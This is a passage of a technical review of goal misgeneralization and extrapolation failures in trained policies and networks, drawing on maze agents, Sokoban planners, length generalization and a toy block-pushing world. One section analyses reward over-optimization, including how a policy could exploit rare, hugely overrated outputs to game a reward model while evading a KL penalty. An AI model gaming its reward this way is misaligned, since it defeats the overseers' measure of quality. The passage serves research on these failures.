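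Halfway through the network, the image has become 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels with high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used them, they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

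Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer was often enough to send the mouse to a spot with no cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing all eleven channels, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in other ways.

The researchers could also change the agent's attraction to the cheese and to the corner separately. They recorded the network's internal values with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting the difference as the agent moved around made it much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there, and doing both at once produced both effects. Adding the cheese difference or subtracting the corner difference had little effect, so neither could be used to both strengthen and weaken a goal. Mini and colleagues conclude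 that the network pursues several goals, depending on the situation.

An earlier forum post by the same team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), warns against reducing these goals to "get the cheese" and "go to the corner", since the mouse sometimes does neither. One reader objected that the channels might encode only where the agent believes the cheese is, not a motivation to get it. A team member replied that different channels seem to make the agent more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The experiments fit both descriptions, because changing where the agent believes the cheese is would redirect the mouse in the same way as changing its target.

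*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) looks for the failure nearer the network's output, where some channels signal a direction to move. One of them signals "go right". When its total activation was high at a fork in training-like mazes, the cheese was to the right 98% of the time. In mazes where the cheese could be further from the corner, the cheese was to the right in only 33% of such cases, and the corner was to the right in the rest. The mouse went right in 98% of these cases in both kinds of maze. The later layers used the signal as before, but it now often pointed to the corner.

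A similar channel signals "go up". Setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised how often the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel affects the mouse's moves, but the author chose mazes in which going up would rarely help. To explain the corner's influence, the author guesses that the network learned to go to the corner first and the cheese second, and that training stopped before the old habit had disappeared. Brown and Young's later finding that old values persist makes this guess more plausible, though nobody has tested it by tracking this network through training.

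Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found a bias towards the top right corner in a maze network. But other networks may be organised differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied an agent that collects several kinds of object and found no channels specialised for particular targets.

A commenter on the post by Turner, Mini and colleagues argued that inductive bias must do more than break ties between strategies that earn full reward, because the network learned to go to the corner even though this would often have missed the cheese in training. Another reader doubted that anyone thought inductive bias only broke ties, since training would then usually produce a network that had simply memorised its training data.

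The maze results don't refute the tie-breaking view. "Head for the top right, and go to the cheese once it is close" fairly describes much of what the mouse does, and it would have earned practically the same reward in training as "always go to the cheese". These two strategies nearly tie, even though "go to the corner" alone does not. The networks trained with cheese only in the corner square, or in the 2×2 squares there, are closer to the block world, where the proxy fits perfectly. According to Mini and colleagues, those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top right region, so their behaviour shows no sign of a second goal.

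## How policies fail beyond the range they were trained on

Inductive bias also determines what an agent does at sizes and distances that did not occur in training. Suppose the block starts in column 1 of the 20-wide board and the goal is in column 20. An agent with a ten-square limit pushes the block towards the correct goal but stops in column 11, 9 squares short, and scores −9.

With the goal at the right wall of a board $n$ columns wide and the block starting in column $s$, the agent stops short by

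$$\max(0,\; n - s - 10)$$

squares. From column 1, the shortfall is zero up to a width of 11, one square at 12 and 9 squares at 20. If the block is equally likely to start in any column of the 20-wide board, the agent still succeeds from columns 10 to 20. It fails from the other nine, and the average shortfall over all twenty is 2.25 squares. The scale variable that matters is therefore the distance the block has to travel. A wide board causes trouble only because it allows longer distances.

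A network can learn such a limit without anyone programming it. Suppose an agent keeps track of its pushes, and after $k$ of them its preference for pushing over waiting is $10 - k$. Training could easily produce this decline, because the more often the agent has pushed, the more likely it is that the block has arrived. The preference is positive for the first ten pushes, more than any training board requires, and then it reaches zero and the agent stops.

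### How a network continues a curve

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that straight-line continuation of this kind is typical of the widely used ReLU networks. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so its output is flat on one side of a corner and a straight slope on the other. A network with one input adds up many such units, which produces a line with many corners. Training puts the corners where the data curve. Beyond the data there is no curve to fit, so the last straight piece continues without another corner.

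The theorem concerns a network with two layers, trained by gradient descent on squared error. Pick any direction $v$ from the origin and move a distance $t$ along it. For any further step $h$,

$$f\big((t + h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends only on the direction and the training data. The gap between the network's slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Any ReLU network must become linear eventually, because it has a finite number of pieces, and the theorem adds how quickly this happens. The proof assumes an idealised network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitesimal steps. But ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way in experiments, and their outputs became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

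A network might learn $y = x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1. At the right edge, the curve has a slope of 2, and the line that continues it is $y = 2x - 1$.

| $x$ | Straight continuation | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 19 | 100 | 81 |

The error is $(x - 1)^2$, so it starts small and grows without limit. A real network's last piece would have a slightly different slope, but the pattern would be the same. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, trained a network of eight ReLU units on points from this curve between 0 and 1. It fit that range very well, with a mean squared error of about 0.00005, but its output between 1 and 2 was a straight line. When they supplied $x^2$ as a second input, the network did much better outside the training range, because the target was now a linear function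 of its inputs.

Networks built from other kinds of unit fail differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the same curve between −3 and 3. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, gave about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the right answer is 40,000.

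Kang and colleagues found that networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar data. This constant is close to the single answer that would have done best on average in training. In the block world, most useful actions in training are pushes to the right, so an agent that fell back on its most common action would solve the larger board by luck. Success on a larger board therefore does not prove that the agent has learned the intended rule.

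### When extrapolation succeeds

In a second theorem, Xu and colleagues show that a ReLU network makes no errors outside its training data if the target is linear and the data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, errors outside the training range were much larger.

The goal's position in the block world causes a similar problem. If the goal is always in the last column, the training boards cover only a single line in the plane of board width and goal position. The theorem then gives no guarantee for the larger board or the moved goal. Xu and colleagues connect this kind of problem to spurious correlations, giving the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

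Rocha and colleagues propose a more general criterion, arguing that a model extrapolates correctly only when what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. The architecture must be able to express the true rule exactly (representability), and the training data must be enough to distinguish that rule from the others the architecture can express (observability). A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ over an interval that includes the corner at 0 meets both conditions and continues the function almost perfectly. A ReLU network can also express a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on only three teeth fails the observability condition and will get the other forty-seven wrong.

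By this criterion, the problem on the 20-wide board is observability. The intended rule is to push right while the goal's column minus the block's column is positive. That difference is linear, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly and apply the rule at any distance. But the network can also represent a rule that stops after ten squares, and both rules produce the same actions on the training boards.

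The criterion may be too strict for policies. A policy usually only has to rank the available actions correctly, so errors in its estimates matter only if they change the ranking. The network that gives 5 instead of 9 at $x = 3$ still ranks $x = 3$ above $x = 2$. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that a network whose output levels off can stay close to a target that also levels off without having learned anything about it.

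A policy can also fail because its network cannot represent the right function beyond the training range. A graph neural network updates each point in a set of connected points using messages from its neighbours. It can find shortest paths by repeatedly taking the smallest value of "neighbour's distance plus length of the connection". Xu and colleagues found that such networks work well on larger graphs than those in training if the designer builds in the nonlinear step (here, taking the minimum), so that the learned part only has to add.

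However, the number of message rounds still limits the distances the network can compute. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that a network with $L$ rounds cannot compute shortest paths longer than $L$. In one of its tasks, the training grids were no larger than 3×3 or 4×2, and the test grids ranged from 4×4 to 10×10. Opposite corners are 4 steps apart in an empty 3×3 grid and 18 steps apart in an empty 10×10 grid. A network with ten rounds could compute every distance in the training grids but not the longest ones in the test grids, however much it trained.

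### Starting farther from the goal

These results are about functions, whereas a policy makes a series of choices, each affecting the next. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) derives a bound on how badly an agent can do when it starts a test somewhere it never started in training. The main example is the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid. The agent can't see its position and is told only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. In training it starts within three steps of the goal, and in one test it starts 50 steps away.

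The agent could in principle treat every history of moves and observations as a separate case, but there are infinitely many of them. So it sorts histories into a limited number of groups, called abstract states, and acts the same way throughout each group. Let $\pi^\phi$ be the best policy for the grouped version of the training task, and $\pi^*$ the best possible policy for the test. In simplified notation, the bound on the return lost in the test is

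$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^\phi) \leq \frac{1}{1 - \gamma} \sum_{d} \left[ \left(\varepsilon_r + \frac{\gamma}{2} V_{\max}\, \varepsilon_p\right) + \left(\delta_r + \frac{\gamma}{2} V_{\max}\, \delta_p\right) \right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value of a state. The first bracket is the error from grouping, where $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ measure how far the groups misrepresent the rewards and the movements between states. The second is the error from the shift, where $\delta_r$ and $\delta_p$ measure how far the grouped training task differs from the grouped test task. The sum's two terms weight these errors by how often $\pi^*$ and $\pi^\phi$ visit each state in the test, so an error in a state that neither policy visits adds nothing to the sum.

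The bound can be small even if training and test share no starting positions, but the grouped task has to match. In hot and cold, knowing which of eight directions to move in is enough, and this works the same way at 50 steps as at three.

Mustakim and Lehnert list four reasons for a poor result. The groups may be too coarse to express a good policy, or the agent may have trained too little to learn about all of them. During the test, the agent may enter groups it rarely or never visited in training. Or the grouped tasks may differ, so that the best policy for one is wrong for the other.

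The last two reasons correspond fairly well to the two block-world failures. On the larger board, an agent that groups situations by how far it has moved the block enters groups it has never visited, because every distance above nine squares is new. If an agent instead groups situations only by whether the block has reached the right wall, it meets the same groups as before when the goal moves, but reaching the wall no longer earns the best score.

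They also show why fewer groups can help. With $N$ abstract states and $T$ steps of training, the expected share of the test that the agent spends in states it never visited is

$$\frac{N - 1}{T + N - 1}.$$

With 1,000 training steps, the formula gives about 1% for 11 abstract states and 50% for 1,001. Grouping does more harm when there are too few abstract states, so the best number lies in between. The formula assumes that every pattern of visits in the test is equally likely. Doubling the size of the board breaks this assumption because the new distances are the ones missing from training. The formula illustrates the trade-off but can't predict how often a real agent will fail.

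The same trade-off appeared in hot and cold when Mustakim and Lehnert varied how many recent moves and observations the agent could remember. Starting 50 steps from the goal, the agent made many mistakes with a memory of one or two steps and the fewest with four. With longer memories, it met sequences that had never occurred in training, and it moved at random when it did. Mustakim and Lehnert worked out these policies by listing all possible sequences near the goal, so the result doesn't show that a trained network would find the right grouping by itself.

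*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) offers some indirect evidence from trained networks. Zhao compared agents in grids from 6×6 to 10×10. Performance generally fell as the grids got larger, but it fell more slowly for an agent that could consider only a few objects at a time when planning than for a similar agent without this limit.

### Larger maps, extra actuators and longer plans

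Enlarging the environment doesn't always hurt a policy's performance much. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) tested a policy for pursuers chasing an evader on eight maps of real places, then on larger, more detailed versions of the same maps, with no further training. The number of points on a map rose from around 200 to between 616 and 1,074. The success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.89 for Times Square and from 0.97 to 0.82 for the Eiffel Tower. It stayed at 0.99 for one map and rose for two others, and the average over all eight fell from 0.81 to 0.77. On the larger maps, a pursuer succeeded by getting within two points of the evader instead of one. This is roughly the same physical distance, because those maps are twice as fine, but the looser standard makes the comparison less direct.

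In *Breaking the Grid*, Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set of actions instead of the world. Their agent crosses a maze by combining actuators, one of which does nothing while the others push in evenly spaced directions. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses 0.05 points per step. An agent that never reaches the target scores −4.95. The table gives median scores over ten training runs for their method and an older one, DNC.

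| Change after training | New method, actuators ordered by direction | DNC, actuators ordered by direction | New method, actuators in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58 | 9.57 | 9.50 |
| Two more actuators | 8.28 | −4.45 | −4.95 |
| Four more actuators | −4.48 | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| Eight more actuators | −4.95 | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| Same actuators, shuffled | −4.95 | −4.95 | −4.95 |

With ordered actuators, the new method lost little performance when two actuators were added, but nearly all of it when four were added. Shuffling the actuators without changing their number made every policy fail immediately.

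However, adding actuators can change more than the scale of the problem. The network outputs continuous numbers, which the algorithm converts into positions on the list of actuators. If the list is ordered by direction, making it slightly longer presumably means each output still selects an actuator with roughly the same direction as before. If the order is random, neighbouring positions are unrelated, so adding even two actuators changes what the outputs mean. This would explain why performance in the last column collapses immediately.

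The closest real counterpart to the 20-wide board comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on 10×10 boards. Its final layers accept only that size, so the full network can't play on a larger board. But when the researchers replaced those layers with simple readouts of the network's internal plan, the remaining network solved some much larger puzzles, including one of 13×17.

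Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out how the network plans. It marks the squares next to each box and each target, then extends a path from both ends, one square at a time. The researchers got the agent to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They explain that the stronger weights stabilise longer paths.

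If each extension of a path kept 90% of the signal, 43% would remain after 8 squares but less than 2% after 38. The real network is more complicated, and one solved level doesn't establish a success rate. Still, the result suggests that a network can have the right goal and a sound way of planning, yet fail because its plans don't reach far enough. Other recurrent networks, trained on small mazes, have solved mazes as large as 99×99.

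### Longer sequences in language models

In language models, researchers study length more than any other scale variable. Length generalization means performing a task on inputs with more tokens (words or pieces of words) than any in training. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that reliable generalization to much longer inputs is still hard to achieve, even with careful tuning of the training procedure and of the signals that mark each token's position.

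The problem is especially awkward for models designed to process long texts with less computation. In a standard transformer, every token can draw on every earlier one, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Other designs avoid this growth, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports that they often fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. A model trained with windows of 8,000 tokens may be unable to retrieve information from a text of 128,000. Some designs connect tokens in fixed patterns, which may miss links at new distances. Others carry forward a running summary of the text, which may not preserve information over longer gaps. Training at the full length would often take too much computation.

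How a model divides up a problem can matter more than the problem's total length. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares a model that evaluates nested expressions in one long chain of reasoning with a model that solves each subproblem in a separate call and returns the result. One experiment limited training to problems whose full working took fewer than 595 tokens, and another limited it to problems nested fewer than ten levels deep.

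Both models were nearly perfect below these limits. Above them, the single-chain model's accuracy fell sharply with length and steadily with depth. The recursive model stayed accurate at greater depths and at most greater lengths. Its accuracy dropped only for the longest problems, where some of the individual calls were longer than any in training. So an expression can be outside the single-chain model's training range even when the recursive model handles it entirely in pieces of familiar size. The argument for small abstract state spaces is similar, since a distant start is harmless there if the agent's groups are the same as before.

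A related technique lets a model summarise its reasoning at intervals and continue from the summary. In the Sudoku experiments of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, each segment stayed about as long as in training, while the total reasoning length varied by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as different from length generalization and much simpler, because no segment goes far beyond the training range.

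Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer can achieve length generalization on a task if a simple enough program for it exists in RASP, a language that describes the operations transformers can perform. The conjecture resembles the representability condition of Rocha and colleagues, but it requires the rule to be simple as well as expressible. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) discusses the conjecture and proves a more limited result, that under certain conditions a model made by combining others handles a combined task at a given length, provided each component already handles its own part at that length.

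### When optimisation leaves the range by itself

In the examples so far, a tester made the world larger. Optimisation can also take a system beyond its training data, even if nobody changes the world. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgments. As the language model's scores rise, its outputs move away from the reward model's training data, where the scores are most accurate. Gao and colleagues found that true quality rises at first and then falls, and that it falls more slowly when the reward model is larger or trained on more data.

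A similar rise and fall can occur without a learned reward model. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the environment, the true reward and the proxy, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and later dropped.

They explain this geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the possible points fill a shape with flat sides. Optimisation moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the point reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

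For example, suppose an agent can make up to three visits in total to two squares, averaging $x$ visits to the first and $y$ to the second. The designer wants only visits to the second square, but the proxy is $2x + y$. Starting from no visits, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase $x$ and $y$ in the ratio 2 to 1, until the agent reaches the three-visit limit at $x = 2$ and $y = 1$. There the proxy is 5 and the true reward is 1. The agent can then raise the proxy further only by replacing visits to the second square with visits to the first. It ends at $x = 3$ and $y = 0$, where the proxy is 6 and the true reward is 0. This is close to regime change by selection, since the proxy and the true reward rise together until optimisation reaches the limit and then move in opposite directions.

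A common safeguard is to penalise the trained model for departing from the model it started as. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{reward}] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the success of this penalty depends on how often the reward makes very large errors. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that huge ones are extraordinarily rare, the best policy under a weak enough penalty can be as useful as one likes. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

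The KL penalty can be very small for a policy that only occasionally produces an output the reward model enormously overrates. Suppose the original model produces outputs overrated by at least a million points with probability $10^{-12}$, which is consistent with a heavy-tailed error whose tail probability falls as $1/x^2$. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 1,000 points to the average reward but only about 0.02 to the KL divergence. The other 99.9% of outputs stay as they were, so the model is hardly any more useful. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an error of a million would be so improbable that raising its probability to one in a thousand would add about 500 million to the divergence.

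Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails. The failure is therefore more a possibility for other sources of reward than a problem found in the models they tested. Majka and El-Mhamdi reach a compatible result without earlier work's assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When the tails are light, dependence between the error and the goal doesn't change the nature of the effect. They also give an example in which over-optimisation still occurs with a heavy-tailed error and a light-tailed goal.

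In these cases, less optimisation would have kept the system closer to the range where its reward was reliable. It would not have helped the block-pushing agent on the 20-wide board, where the reward was correct but the policy failed to extend to the new width. A KL penalty would not help either, because it would keep the agent close to its earlier behaviour, which already includes stopping after ten squares.

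## How to tell which failure has occurred

An agent in the block world can be wrong about where to push the block, how far to push it, or both. Suppose it trains on the ten-column, one-row board, with the goal always in column 10 and the block starting in any column. Four strategies then score a perfect 0 in every training episode: pushing the block to the goal, pushing it to the right wall, and a version of each that stops after ten squares. The ten-square limit never matters in training because no episode needs more than nine pushes.

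Two tests can distinguish the two failures. In both, the block starts in column 1. The first test keeps the board ten columns wide and moves the goal to column 6. The second widens the board to 20 columns and leaves the goal at the right wall.

| Strategy | Training | Goal moved | Board doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push to the right wall | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Push towards the goal, at most ten squares | 0 | 0 | −9 |
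| Push right, at most ten squares | 0 | −4 | −9 |

Either failure can therefore occur without the other. Moving the goal shows which agents head for the wall, and doubling the board shows which agents have a limit. Each test detects its failure whether or not the agent also has the other one.

A test that makes both changes at once can mislead. On a 20-wide board with the goal in column 15, both agents with a limit stop in column 11 and score −4, so the score doesn't show which one was heading for the goal. If the goal is in column 11, the agent that pushes right for at most ten squares lands on it and scores 0, although it fails both tests when the changes are made separately.

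These strategies are invented and their scores are just arithmetic, so they can't show whether trained networks ever have one fault without the other. The clearest evidence on that question comes from networks that solve mazes.

### Larger mazes and new starting points

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks to take a picture of a maze, with its start and goal marked, and produce a second picture showing only the shortest path. These networks are not policies, because they learn from solved examples instead of from reward and never move through the maze. But they are recurrent, meaning they apply the same layers repeatedly, so researchers can run them for more iterations in a test than in training.

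The training set contained 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels, and the test set 10,000 mazes of 13×13. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes. With five more iterations, some solved over 70%.

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied two later networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, which other teams had trained on the same 9×9 mazes. The start of each maze was a dead end, with only one open neighbour. The mazes also had no loops, so only one route connected any two points. The researchers varied the size, the start and the loops separately.

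| Change from training | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy 1.00 | Accuracy 1.00 |
| Larger mazes, up to 99×99 | Accuracy 1.00 at every size | Nearly perfect at first, lower beyond 59×59 |
| Start can have several neighbours, still 9×9 | Accuracy 0.72 | Accuracy 0.94 |
| Some loops | Accuracy falls rapidly | Accuracy falls rapidly |

The test used 100 mazes of each size, and DT-Net needed 3,000 iterations to solve all the largest ones. Counting only the places where a path can go, a 9×9 maze is a 5×5 grid and a 99×99 maze is a 50×50 grid, so DT-Net went from 25 places to 2,500 without an error. But when the start could have several exits, it failed on more than a quarter of mazes no bigger than its training mazes.

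PI-Net handles new starts better than DT-Net but large mazes worse. The two networks therefore roughly match the two middle rows of the block-world table, though PI-Net's difficulty with size was partly computational. PI-Net relies on a numerical solver to find the state in which its iterations settle. At what appears to have been the solver's original setting of 40, it failed on every 49×49 maze. When Knutson and colleagues raised the setting to 1,000, the same trained network achieved high accuracy.

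Something other than the learned rule can thus cause a policy to fail when the size changes. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the cause was the fixed-size output layer.

The number of objects is another scale variable that some policies handle well. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Sokoban agents trained on levels with four boxes can also solve levels with more, and that the agent it studied still formed internal plans with five or six boxes. It attributes this to the agent planning by searching for routes between boxes and targets, which works for any number of them.

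### Dead-end filling

DT-Net's success on larger mazes and its failure on mazes with loops could both come from dead-end filling, a simple way to solve a maze. The procedure repeatedly fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until no such squares are left. In a maze without loops, only the path from start to goal remains. But every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the procedure never fills it, and the loop stays in the answer.

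DT-Net also left loops in its answers. Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and with different numbers of loops. DT-Net gave the same output as dead-end filling on 98.8% of them, including the same wrong answers.

This would explain why extra iterations helped DT-Net with larger mazes but not with mazes that have loops. Larger mazes have longer dead ends, which take more rounds to fill, but no number of rounds removes a loop. In the tests with loops, running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations changed nothing.

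However, dead-end filling does not explain DT-Net's failures with new starts. The procedure never fills the start, so it would clear the side branches there and solve these mazes. Knutson and colleagues therefore conclude that DT-Net learned dead-end filling only approximately. Its mistakes were often at or next to the start, and the share of mazes it got wrong stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew. Both facts suggest a local problem that has little to do with distance.

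Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with loops, which they made by removing each inner wall with probability $p$. Raising $p$ from 0 to just 0.01 greatly improved accuracy across all the test mazes, especially for DT-Net. A 9×9 maze has 16 removable walls, so this puts a loop in about 15% of the training mazes:

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15.$$

But adding loops to the training mazes made the networks worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. The DT-Net trained without loops had solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. It also became hard to match the new networks' answers to any known procedure.

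One possible reason is that each step of dead-end filling depends only on a square and its neighbours. Choosing the shorter of two routes requires comparing their lengths, which in a larger maze are greater than any in training. Nobody has shown that this happened inside the networks, but if it did, fixing one failure introduced the other.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failure with loops may be a case of goal misgeneralization, though the term fits only loosely because the network takes no actions. The lesson for policies is that the same trained network can extrapolate to much larger inputs and still fail when a feature that was fixed in training changes.

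### Finding the variable that changed

The block world and the mazes suggest three criteria for diagnosing a failure: which variable changed, whether the error grows with distance from the training range, and which additional training data fixes the failure. These criteria are a proposal, not an established method, and each has exceptions.

For the first, it helps to have a list of the things that can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, derive one from a single step of interaction. If $s$ is the state, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward, then

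$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\, p(o \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, o)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

Each of the five factors gives one component, and a shift is a change in at least one component. The initial-state distribution determines how episodes start, and the observation mechanism determines what the agent sees. Policy implementation covers changes such as running the policy at lower numerical precision. The transition dynamics determine how the world responds to actions, and the reward mechanism determines what earns reward.

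Unfortunately, moving the goal and doubling the board change the same component, the initial-state distribution, because the layout of the board is part of the state in which an episode starts. When Wibowo and colleagues classify published experiments, they likewise put a study that moved a block-pushing agent's targets under the same component as one that enlarged mazes from 5×5 to 9×9.

The two tests can be separated by whether they change the reward mechanism or the transition dynamics, but only if the state leaves out the goal's position and the board's width. Without the goal's position, moving the goal changes the reward for the same action in the same state. Without the board's width, doubling the board changes the transition dynamics, because a push to the right from column 10 used to do nothing and now moves the block to column 11. An agent that can see the goal and the walls has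 both in its state, so this separation comes only from how the state is defined.

Knowing which component changed is also not enough to predict how much harm a shift does. Wibowo and colleagues compare published results from a driving simulator, where changes in weather and in road layout both count as changes to the initial state. One agent, SVEA, scored about 8% above its training level under mild changes in weather and light, but lost about 96% of its score on new road layouts.

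The harm a shift causes also doesn't reveal its source, because the same shift can affect algorithms differently. Wibowo and colleagues built a grid world in which obstacles started moving partway through training. Of the five kinds of shift they tried, this was the one a DQN agent recovered from best and a PPO agent recovered from worst. They leave identifying an unknown source of shift to future work.

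Methods for finding the changed variable exist for prediction models. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents one that first checks whether a change in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, badly affected some subgroup. If so, it searches for the variables responsible. The method needs data from the new conditions, and an expert has to decide beforehand how large a subgroup or a change has to be to matter.

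In a simulated environment, a more direct method is to undo the changes one at a time. For example, three of the four strategies fail on the 20-wide board with the goal in column 15. If the agent succeeds once the goal is back at the wall, the moved goal was responsible. If it succeeds once the board is back to ten columns, with the goal still away from the wall, the larger board was responsible. An agent with both faults fails in both cases. The same method would show what went wrong in Marton's lava world, where the goal and the lava moved together.

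### Whether the error grows with distance

Growing error alone does not show that extremal extrapolation has occurred. An agent that can't push the block more than ten squares does worse as the board gets larger, and a ReLU network's error can grow in a similar way outside its training range.

The agent that pushes to the wall does worse as the goal moves further from the wall, but for a given distance, the size of the board doesn't affect its error. If the goal is four columns from the wall, the agent misses by four squares whether the board is 10 columns wide or 100.

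The more useful check is therefore to keep the altered arrangement fixed and vary only the scale. By this check, DT-Net's trouble with new start positions is a failure of arrangement, because it failed on about the same share of mazes at every size.

Keeping the arrangement fixed is harder than it sounds. Consider a program that carries out dead-end filling perfectly, in mazes where each removable wall is missing with probability 0.01. It gives the right answer only when there are no loops. A maze built on a $k \times k$ grid has $(k-1)^2$ removable walls, so the program's accuracy is

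$$0.99^{(k-1)^2}.$$

The program's accuracy is 85% for 9×9 mazes, 44% for 19×19 mazes and practically zero for 99×99 mazes. The program works at any size, and its accuracy falls only because larger mazes are more likely to contain a loop. A researcher who plotted accuracy against size might wrongly blame extrapolation. To hold the arrangement fixed, the researcher would have to fix the number of loops rather than the probability of removing a wall.

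### Which training data cures the failure

If the designer adds ten-wide boards with the goal away from the wall, pushing to the wall no longer earns full reward, but a ten-square limit still doesn't reduce reward because no board requires more than nine pushes. If the designer instead adds 20-wide boards with the goal at the wall, the limit reduces reward, while pushing to the wall and pushing to the goal still earn the same reward. If only one of these additions fixes the agent's behavior, that indicates which fault it had.

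Prediction models provide some evidence that a diagnosis can point to the right cure. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in error into three parts. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average error on cases with features $x$ in training and in the test, and let $S$ be a distribution over features that are common in both. Then

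$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The first bracket is the part due to an increase in familiar cases that were always harder. The middle term is the part due to a change in the relation between features and outcomes. The last bracket is the part due to cases that were rare or absent in training.

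In one experiment, a model learned from West Virginia census data to predict whether people had a job. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia but only 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation, and adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another experiment, the model had trained only on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the drop in accuracy mostly to unfamiliar cases, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%.

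In both experiments the diagnosis led to a fix that worked, but the researchers had built the shifts and already knew which failure had occurred. The method also can't be applied directly to whole boards in the block world, because it compares errors on cases that occur in both training and test, and no test board occurs in training. The boards would first have to be described by some feature whose values occur in both, such as the block's distance from the wall.

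A successful fix can also mislead about which failure occurred, because retraining may change the policy in several ways. Training on mazes with loops improved DT-Net's overall accuracy but weakened its extrapolation to larger mazes, which someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed.

Some changes fix several faults at once, so their success doesn't show which fault was present. Zhao worked with agents that set their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. Zhao expects better estimates to reduce both the pursuit of wrong goals and failures of capability, because they lead an agent to reject more bad targets and reflect a better understanding of what it can do. Those failures differ from regime change and extremal extrapolation, but the same problem would arise with a remedy that helped with both of these.

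### The coordinate objection

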